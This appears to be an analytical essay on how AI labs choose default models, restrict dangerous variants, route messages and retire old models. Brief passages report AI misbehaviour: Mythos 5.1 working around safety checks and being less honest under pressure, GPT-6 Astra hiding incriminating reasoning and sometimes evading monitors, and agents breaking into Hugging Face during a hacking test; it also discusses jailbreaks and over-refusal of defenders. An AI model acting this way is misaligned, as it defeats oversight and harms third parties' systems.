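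OpenAI's newer documents address stages in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety evidence before a company continues a frontier training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides OpenAI's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. Switching between two models that are already public happens entirely within external deployment.

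Anthropic and Google also built their safety frameworks around dangerous capabilities, so a similar gap is likely. Their published statements about particular defaults are more practical. After users complained, Anthropic explained why it had made medium effort the default in Claude Code. Google has promoted Gemini 4 Hydrogen for agents without explaining how it decides which prompts the model will answer in the Gemini app.

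A company could estimate how much a change of default matters for safety by comparing the outgoing and incoming models on ordinary conversations, without repeating every launch test. It could review rollbacks the same way. When OpenAI withdrew HH in April 2025, it had to act within days, and GG was probably the better of the two. But GG then remained the default for a time, even though Altman had publicly called it too sycophantic. OpenAI could have done a follow-up review to check whether an older version would have been safer.

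## Keeping a variant opt-in or restricted

A company with doubts about a model can still release it without making it the default. It can require people to take a step to get it, such as opening a menu, paying or passing a background check. Each of these barriers stops different people, and companies often put them up for reasons other than safety.

| Barrier | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop | Usual purpose |
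|---|---|---|---|
| A menu choice | People who keep the default | Anyone who opens the menu | Speed, cost or simplicity |
| A paid plan | People who can't or won't pay | Anyone with a payment card | Price and capacity |
| An administrator's permission | Employees on their work accounts | The same employees on personal accounts | Cost, confidentiality or legal compliance |
| An application with vetting | People who can't show a legitimate need | Approved users who misuse their access or have it stolen | Safety |
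| No release | All customers | The company's own staff and agents | Safety, sometimes capacity |

Requiring users to select a riskier model from a menu hardly slows anyone looking for a dangerous capability. It mainly protects people who would otherwise get that model without asking for it.

Payment isn't much of an obstacle to an attacker either. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives Astra's API price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so using a million of each would cost $48. Companies mostly charge for strong models because the models are expensive to run, and the price can change while a model's risks stay the same. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for usage, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos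 5 Change AI Security*.

Withholding a model from customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, still leaves some risk, because the company's own agents can do damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

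### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic has split one model into a public version and a restricted one. In spring 2026, it considered its new Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released a public version called Fable, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The restricted version is still called Mythos.

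The current pair came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are the same underlying model. Fable, which is available to paying subscribers and developers, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

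Anthropic recommends a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding and office work. Anthropic's stated reason is that it built Fable for long and difficult technical projects. A typical customer therefore probably doesn't need Mythos, and couldn't get it without applying.

The split addresses deliberate misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives the examples of developing biological weapons and breaking into critical public infrastructure. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain.

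The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the newer model also fell short of that higher threshold, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would cross it. In one test, 13 of 16 people working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet graders had never given a plan from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos could evidently save legitimate researchers a lot of time, which gives Anthropic a reason to offer it to some people rather than withhold it from everyone.

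The split does much less to address faults in the model's own behaviour, because both versions share them. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When Anthropic's staff used it, it worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Vetting customers corrects neither fault, and Fable's biology and hacking filters were designed for a different problem.

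### When Fable's safeguards trigger

Classifiers, programs that check for prohibited content, monitor conversations with Fable. When they flag a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

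Both fallbacks are older than Opus 5.5, the cheaper model Anthropic recommends. A security engineer who pays for Anthropic's strongest public model can therefore get a weaker answer than Opus 5.5 might have given. But Opus 5.5 has its own cybersecurity safeguards, which security teams can apply to have adjusted.

Anthropic has good reason to restrict Opus 5.5 as well. Without safeguards, Opus scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. On a protein design test, Opus scored 82.6% and Mythos scored 85.1%. If Anthropic restricted only Mythos, its top model, an attacker could switch to the everyday Opus and lose little capability.

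The safeguards also catch many harmless requests. At the June launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in exactly 5% of a million sessions, and 100 of those sessions are malicious. Even if the safeguards catch all 100, the other 49,900 sessions they interrupt are harmless. Loosening the safeguards until they trigger in 1% of sessions would spare about 40,000 harmless sessions, but might let some of the malicious ones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful attacker could do.

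Mowshowitz defended the original setting in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos, and that Opus stayed available on the same terms as before. Without Fable, someone who dislikes being moved to Opus 5% of the time would be using Opus all the time.

This is a good answer for most customers, but 5% is an average, and a biologist might trigger the safeguards every day while a novelist never does. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. A laboratory that got 200 blocks a week before the change would get about 30 after it, if its work were typical. A virology or toxicology group would probably benefit less, because Anthropic kept blocking work in those fields that could also help someone make a weapon.

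The safety of a public version depends on its filters. In June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) traces the controls to a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When the models returned in July, Fable had a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. A jailbreak is a more serious problem for Fable than for Mythos because anyone with a subscription can use Fable.

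The boundary between the two versions also changes. Since version 5.1, Fable has let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic has also built Mythos 5.1 into Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. All Enterprise customers can use the product, so they benefit from the restricted model without being able to give it arbitrary instructions. For defenders who only want to fix their own software, this may be better than applying for direct access.

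### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI briefly used a stricter barrier in June 2026. It had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but after the US government asked it to limit the release, it began with a small group of trusted partners. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

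OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI gave the government names and the government responded with feedback. Anthropic, by contrast, had disputed the order restricting its models but had to comply.

Applicants for Anthropic's Mythos have to show what they need it for, whereas the June preview had no published criteria and no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was using its existing legal powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics warned that officials could use such a system to favour some companies over others. OpenAI itself argued that this process shouldn't become permanent, because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems.

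The argument for the preview was that it gave OpenAI more time to study Sol's risks and safeguards. OpenAI rated Sol below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI was still unsure how people might combine the model with other tools. It planned two more weeks of human testing and wanted to use the preview to learn how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work.

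The restriction covered all three models, including Luna. Within about two months, Luna went from being available only to a government-reviewed list of customers to being the default for free users. A restriction can therefore be a temporary stage in a model's release rather than a lasting judgement that the model is unsuitable as a default.

### Astra, rated Critical and on sale

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, crossed the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

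OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards, then launched it on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, would get it first, and that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers would get it within days.

The rating describes what Astra can do with suitable access, and ordinary subscribers can't use all of that capability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explained that the general release could review code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked tasks such as creating exploits. These limits help explain why OpenAI released Astra generally after restricting GPT-5.6, a less capable model, to a few partners.

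Fewer people can use the advanced capabilities of a restricted variant. OpenAI planned to give access to a small group of testers first, then expand it through Daybreak Blue, the tier it recommends for most defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a second tier, Daybreak Red, with models trained specifically for security work. One is GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) presented it as a response to defenders' complaints that the leading models refused too many of their requests.

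OpenAI and Anthropic have similar arrangements but label them differently. Anthropic gives the version with looser safeguards its own name, while "GPT-6 Astra" can refer to the model with either set of safeguards. The shared name can mislead people who compare test results. For example, OpenAI's published Astra scores on one exploit test came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, not the one subscribers get.

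The paid plan therefore contributes little to Astra's safety, which depends on how well its safeguards work. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account reviews should stop some of the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse, but a patient attacker can try more than once.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Limiting access to trusted customers doesn't prevent this, so OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before continuing, while in the API the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

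GPT-6.2 followed in November with stricter cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) noted that these might hinder some vulnerability research. Rojas reported that Astra and the cheaper Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

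Sol's Critical rating is the more surprising one if you expect Critical models to be specialist tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work, and Plus subscribers could use it in Work and Codex from launch day. OpenAI evidently doesn't see the rating as a reason to restrict a model to vetted customers, provided it is satisfied with the safeguards.

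### When an administrator chooses

In a business account, an administrator decides whether to allow a model and may never use it themselves. They can enable it for thousands of employees at once, or leave it unavailable by doing nothing. Providers therefore have to set a default for administrators too.

From January 2026, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. It left them off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. The reason was unrelated to how safely the models answered: they were outside Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the region.

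GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was more cautious with its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. When it added Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts had to enable the model before their programmers could select it. Individual subscribers could select it themselves.

The provider's choice of default can matter a lot if administrators change settings as rarely as other users do. Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers with 2,000 employees each, and 60% of administrators never change the setting. Turning a new model on by default rather than off would give 1.2 million more employees access to it. Far fewer would use it if they had to select it from a menu, but many could be using it without knowing if the product selected it for them.

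An administrator may have good reasons to refuse a model that is safe for an ordinary user. Anthropic normally keeps data from Fable for 30 days to check for misuse, and that retention could be a problem for a law firm or a hospital. Anthropic is developing a system that would run these checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the retention period. This protects their confidentiality but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if someone at one of those companies misuses the model.

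### Does opting in amount to informed consent?

Someone gives informed consent to a risk if they understand it, have a reasonable alternative and accept it freely. It also has to be their risk to accept. Opting in can meet all of these conditions, but often doesn't.

A security company that applies for Mythos 5.2 to test its own network comes close to giving informed consent. It knows the safeguards are looser because it is asking for looser ones. It employs people who can read the system card, and it could use Fable or Opus instead. If Mythos ignores a restriction and damages the company's test servers, it is fair to say the company accepted that risk. But the company can't consent on behalf of a hospital that an employee might attack with Mythos, so Anthropic vets applicants instead of just warning them.

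A Plus subscriber who selects GPT-6 Astra in Codex because a program won't run probably hasn't read OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but might want to know what it reports. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

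The same document reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. So the subscriber may well have picked the safer model for their own files, but only by luck. The hacking ability behind the Critical rating mainly threatens the owners of other computer systems, who had no say in the choice.

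## Routers: when the default changes from message to message

A product with a router has no single default model. The router selects a model for each message, so someone who never opens the model picker can get a fast model for one question and a reasoning model for the next. If the company allows it, the router can also override the user's choice of model.

The best-documented example is the router that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) explains that GPT-5 was a group of five models: a standard model, a reasoning model, a smaller version of each, and a "pro" version of the reasoning model. Many users thought it was a single model.

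### How a router chooses

A router has to predict how hard a message is before any model has tried to answer it. It can use the wording of the message, the earlier conversation, any attached files and any request to think carefully to estimate how much a reasoning model would improve the answer. If the estimate is above a threshold, the message goes to the reasoning model. Otherwise it goes to the fast one. The router has to work quickly and cheaply, or it would use up the time and money it is meant to save.

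A router can send a hard question to the fast model, which may give a worse answer, or an easy question to the reasoning model, which makes the user wait for no benefit. Both mistakes are easy to make because a request can look harder or easier than it is. "Can I take these two pills together?" looks simple but may need careful thought, while shortening a ten-page letter is routine despite the letter's length.

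Suppose a router receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them hard. The fast model takes two seconds and costs a tenth of a cent per message, while the reasoning model takes 40 seconds and costs one cent. Both answer 95% of the easy messages well, but the fast model answers 50% of the hard ones well and the reasoning model 90%. The router sends 80 hard messages and 90 easy ones to the reasoning model if its threshold is high, and 95 hard messages and 270 easy ones if its threshold is low.

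| Arrangement | Good answers | Total cost | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model for everything | 905 | $1.00 | 2 seconds |
| Router with a high threshold | 937 | $2.53 | 8 seconds |
| Router with a low threshold | 943 | $4.29 | 16 seconds |
| Reasoning model for everything | 945 | $10.00 | 40 seconds |

The high threshold gives 32 more good answers than the fast model alone, for an extra $1.53. Lowering the threshold adds only six more good answers, costs another $1.76 and makes 180 more people wait 40 seconds for an answer they could have had in two. But the table counts all bad answers equally. A company that cared mainly about safety might accept the lower threshold if the six extra good answers were about drug doses, but not if they were about films.

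The company also has a financial incentive to err toward the fast model, because it costs less to run than the reasoning model, and a user whose hard question is sent there may never find out. The Decoder reported that some ChatGPT users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. Nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI can move the threshold without changing any model or its name.

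Published test scores measure individual models rather than the mix of models that users get through a router. OpenAI ran its launch tests of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

Routing can also make answers less consistent. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that GPT-5's router might sometimes split a query between models and combine answers that subtly contradicted each other. Jiaxuan You couldn't confirm this, but expected routing to last anyway, partly because it lets companies keep using older models for questions whose answers rarely change.

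### The GPT-5 router's first week

GPT-5's router failed on its first day. In a post reprinted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for a chunk of the day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Users couldn't simply go back to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had removed it when it launched GPT-5.

Altman promised to adjust the threshold, show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to turn on the reasoning model manually. On 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users got a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto kept the router on, and OpenAI expected most people to want it. The router did raise the share of free users who used reasoning each day from under 1% to 7%.

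### Routing sensitive messages

In September, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). When the system detected signs of "acute distress", it would have a reasoning model answer, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

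Some outside evidence supported preferring a reasoning model. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face tried more than 350 prompts and found that when users shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 suggested talking to a human half as often as OpenAI's older reasoning model o3, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*.

In late September, users noticed that ChatGPT had begun switching models in the middle of their conversations. Nick Turley replied that OpenAI was testing the new routing for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. Turley explained in the full statement, reprinted by Willison (2025), that these messages could go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

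Lex, a pseudonymous user, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT to try to work out what triggered the switch (*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, 2025). ChatGPT had been given the persona "Nexus". GPT-5 answered a plain request to condense the previous reply. When the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" before making much the same request, a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered instead. A question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's also triggered a switch.

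This is a small sample from a critic of the system, and the router may have reacted to earlier messages rather than to the compliment. Still, the router very likely makes many mistakes of this kind, because real crises are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. It compared detecting them to screening for a rare disease, because it had to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

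Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so fewer than one switch in 20 would involve a real warning sign. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that to almost one in three, but a stricter detector would probably miss more real cases.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to handle distress better. It then began sending sensitive messages to Instant instead of a reasoning model when the user had selected Auto or any non-reasoning model. OpenAI said that Instant now handled these conversations just as well and answered faster. Users who had chosen GPT-4o could still be moved to another model, but it would no longer be a slower one.

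### The December rollback

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model automatically. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select Thinking from a menu to use it. The router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers.

OpenAI said in its release note that it made the change "to maximize choice". This is hard to accept, because free users could already ask for reasoning, and the change removed one way of getting it without adding another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI gave WIRED a better reason, which was that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The company added that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

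WIRED also reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer a complex question. This fits with the growth target in the memo from two months earlier, and with OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to shorten the standard thinking time for people who selected GPT-5.2 Thinking themselves. OpenAI made that change after observing that users preferred faster responses.

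Cost is the other likely reason, since the router had increased free users' use of reasoning models at least sevenfold. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* called the change a cost-saving measure and suggested that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to check which model they were using. OpenAI didn't give cost as a reason. A faster default both saves money and keeps impatient users, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. But few free users had chosen a reasoning model before the router, so OpenAI could expect that most wouldn't choose one after the change.

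### What free users lost

The Decoder and Gizmodo reported that the rollback also ended a safety feature that forwarded messages from people in distress to models better suited to handling them. OpenAI's release note mentions only the switching "for reasoning".

Under the October rule, a free user on Auto who wrote about suicide was already supposed to get an answer from Instant, not from a reasoning model. If that rule was still in force in December, the rollback replaced one version of Instant with a newer one for that message, so the loss was smaller than it sounds. Free users would have lost more if "gpt-5-chat-safety" was a separate, safer model still in use, but OpenAI hasn't described it in enough detail to tell.

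OpenAI defended the change by saying GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests. The table shows the share of difficult test conversations in which each model followed OpenAI's rules. The "mental health" test covers delusions, psychosis and mania. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
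|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 91.5% | 95.5% |

In September, the reasoning model was clearly safer than Instant, so routing distressed users to it made sense. By October, the updated Instant was much safer than the reasoning model. In December, sending someone with signs of psychosis to GPT-5.2 Thinking would probably have made things worse, since it broke the rules in 8.5% of these hard cases, compared with only 0.5% for Instant.

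OpenAI's case is weaker for self-harm. GPT-5.2 Instant broke the rules in 6.2% of the self-harm tests, compared with 3.7% for Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking had also done better than the October version of Instant on both of OpenAI's self-harm tests, so the claim that Instant did "just as well" was already too broad. But small gaps in these scores may mean little, because the same August version of Instant scored 50.7% for emotional reliance in OpenAI's October results and 68.8% in November.

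The tests are also deliberately hard, so they don't measure how many people in distress got a worse answer after the rollback. For the GPT-5.1 models, OpenAI also measured bad responses in real conversations, but it didn't include equivalent figures for GPT-5.2 Instant in its December safety report. OpenAI said the GPT-5.1 results would help it decide whether it needed further protections, "such as routing to specific safer models", so it had treated routing as a backup for a default that did badly.

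The largest measured gap between the two models is on ordinary health questions, which OpenAI's defence doesn't address. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 48% and Thinking scored 63%. On the hardest questions, they scored 17% and 42%. Before December, the ordinary router could have sent a difficult question about chest pain to Thinking even if the person asking wasn't in emotional distress. After that, the person had to know to ask for Thinking. Both models scored about 94% on a narrower version of the test, limited to points that doctors agreed were important, so the gap seems to come more from incomplete answers than from dangerous mistakes.

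GPT-5.2 Instant was also easier to jailbreak. In one test, it resisted 87.8% of attempts, compared with 97.6% for the previous version of Instant and 97.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI attributed some of the decline to grading errors but acknowledged that some of it was real. Free users trying to jailbreak the model therefore faced a weaker default, although the router had never done much to stop them.

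OpenAI was right that distressed free users didn't need a reasoning model in most of the situations the safety router was built for. But that doesn't justify removing the ordinary router as well, and the change probably made the default worse for health questions.

### Routing in late 2026

Automatic switching between models has since become less important in ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it to a settings menu for paying users, under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking". It stayed on for people whose last chat used Auto, and everyone else had to turn it on.

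By October, OpenAI offered automatic extra thinking as a setting for Business accounts but not for Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, who choose a thinking level themselves. Free and Go users have the Think button. More users therefore know how much thinking they are getting, but someone who doesn't recognise that a question is hard will again get a quick answer.

Some of the router's work has moved into the models. Since GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025, OpenAI's fast model has been able to reason briefly about a harder question without passing it to another model. GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still working on the rest. This makes one of the router's two errors, giving an easy question too much thought, less of a problem, because the user can start reading straight away.

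The status of the safety routing is less clear. OpenAI hasn't announced an end to it for paying users, but the company's October 2026 guide to ChatGPT's models doesn't mention it. The safety summaries OpenAI introduced in May 2026 give more context to the model already answering, so OpenAI doesn't have to override anyone's choice of model.

Other companies still route messages, including Google with Auto in Gemini and Anthropic with flagged requests to Fable. Anthropic's system also overrides the user's choice, but mainly to protect other people from misuse. OpenAI's safety router was meant to protect the user, so overriding the user's choice is harder to justify.

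### Overriding a model the user selected

The argument for overriding a user's choice of model is that a safer default can't protect people who have selected GPT-4o, which clinicians had rated clearly worse than the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to switch to a safer model themselves. A temporary switch gives them a better answer during the crisis and lets them keep GPT-4o for everything else, so it intrudes much less than retiring the model.

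The paying users who objected thought the decision should be theirs, but they had no way to turn the routing off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and a model picker that had become "basically UI theater". Lex pointed out that Altman had promised that same month to treat adult users like adults, and argued that giving customers a different model from the one they selected could be deceptive under Australian consumer law.

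Supporters of the router can reply that someone who chooses GPT-4o for its warmth hasn't agreed to a worse answer during a psychotic episode, when they may not be able to weigh the risk. This is a good argument for switching models when the person is at risk, but it doesn't justify switching when someone has only complimented the chatbot.

How much those mistaken switches matter depends on how much harm they do. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. If the selected model would answer 10% of the correctly flagged messages badly and the replacement only 5%, switching would prevent about 22 bad answers, with roughly 450 needless switches for each one. That may be worthwhile if a needless switch makes one reply slightly stiff and a bad answer could contribute to a death.

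But critics can fairly say that needless switches do more harm than this. Someone who confides in a chatbot and suddenly gets a colder reply may feel rejected. People who learn that emotional language triggers the switch can also avoid such language, so the system would miss some of the messages it was built to find. Writers and programmers can complain that they can't rely on a tool that changes without warning.

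OpenAI had little excuse for not telling users when it switched models. Telling users which model is active "when asked" helps only those who already suspect a switch. A visible label could name the model that had answered without announcing that the user seemed to be in distress, which might embarrass them. The Decoder also reported criticism that the system blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. At the time, OpenAI had no reliable way to tell children from adults. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026, which weakened the case for treating every adult as a possible teenager.

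Labeling every switched reply and narrowing the trigger would answer most of the complaints while keeping most of the protection. An off switch is more difficult, because some of the people the router was meant to protect would be among the keenest to use it. One compromise would let adults turn off switching for affectionate messages and questions about the chatbot's persona, but keep it for messages that show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis. Even then, switching is justified only while the replacement model is safer for that particular problem. Between September and October 2025, the safer model for someone with delusions changed from Thinking to Instant, so a company that routes these messages has to repeat the comparison every time it updates either model.

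## Replacing a default and retiring the old model

When ChatGPT's answers start to sound different, users can't tell what OpenAI has done. The company may have changed the model's behaviour without changing its name, made another model the default while leaving the old one in the model picker, or retired the old model so that nobody can select it. These changes feel much the same on the day, but they leave users with different options.

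On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat to be more reliable with facts and give more focused answers. Both versions had the same name, so a subscriber who preferred the earlier one couldn't select it there. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users also kept the model's name, and only OpenAI could undo it.

When a lab changes the default model, users can still go back to the old one. When GPT-6 replaced "Latest" in October 2026, OpenAI stated that the rollout did not retire the older models in the picker, so a paying user who disliked GPT-6 could return to GPT-5.6 Sol. Retiring a model removes that option, even for people who had avoided the default on purpose. It also makes the next default's safety matter more, because many of those people will end up using it.

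Free users can't select another model in Chat, so changing the default has the same effect on them as retiring the old model. When OpenAI moved them to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, they lost access to GPT-5.5 in Chat about ten weeks before OpenAI retired it.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that only the original ChatGPT model lasted as long as the default. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o without warning. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

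OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users. It later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

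GPT-4o then spent six months as an opt-in model, although from September its users sometimes got another model's answer when a conversation turned emotional. On 29 January 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Altman had promised plenty of notice before GPT-4o was retired, but this gave users 15 days. OpenAI retired GPT-5 on the same day, but had announced that retirement three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*.

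Paying users could choose between GPT-4o and its successors for about six months, a long overlap by the standards of 2026, but they didn't know in advance how long it would last. Someone who had built a routine around GPT-4o could reasonably have taken its return as a sign that it would stay. An overlap without an end date also gives people little reason to start switching to a newer model.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts kept GPT-4o longer than other users, until 3 April, inside Custom GPTs (customers' own versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks). Everyone else's old GPT-4o conversations stayed in their accounts, but a newer model answered any further messages in them.

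GPT-4o also remained in the API, but not in the version that ChatGPT's users were trying to save. Wu reports that developers could reach the ChatGPT version through a moving alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, but the most recent dated GPT-4o is still from November 2024.

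### What the protesters wanted

The protest gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 27% expressed relational attachment, describing GPT-4o as a friend or a source of comfort, while 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. Some people had named their chatbot and didn't believe it could exist on another model; one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

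Lai also looked at whether losing the choice of model turned complaints into demands for rights. Only 31 posts used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Of these, 16 (52%) also used the language of rights, consent or having a say, compared with about 15% of the other posts. This link is partly to be expected, because anyone who writes that a change was forced on them is already writing about choice. Posts with coercive words were no more likely than others to express grief, which suggests that grieving users and indignant users had somewhat different complaints.

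*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that people in Japan tend to define themselves more through their relationships. The gap is too large to be chance, but over 90% of the posts came from X, and Naito alone made the final decisions on how to classify the posts, with GPT-5 as a second reader. Many of the English posts were jokes or memes, so the difference may reflect how people write on X in each language as much as how attached they were.

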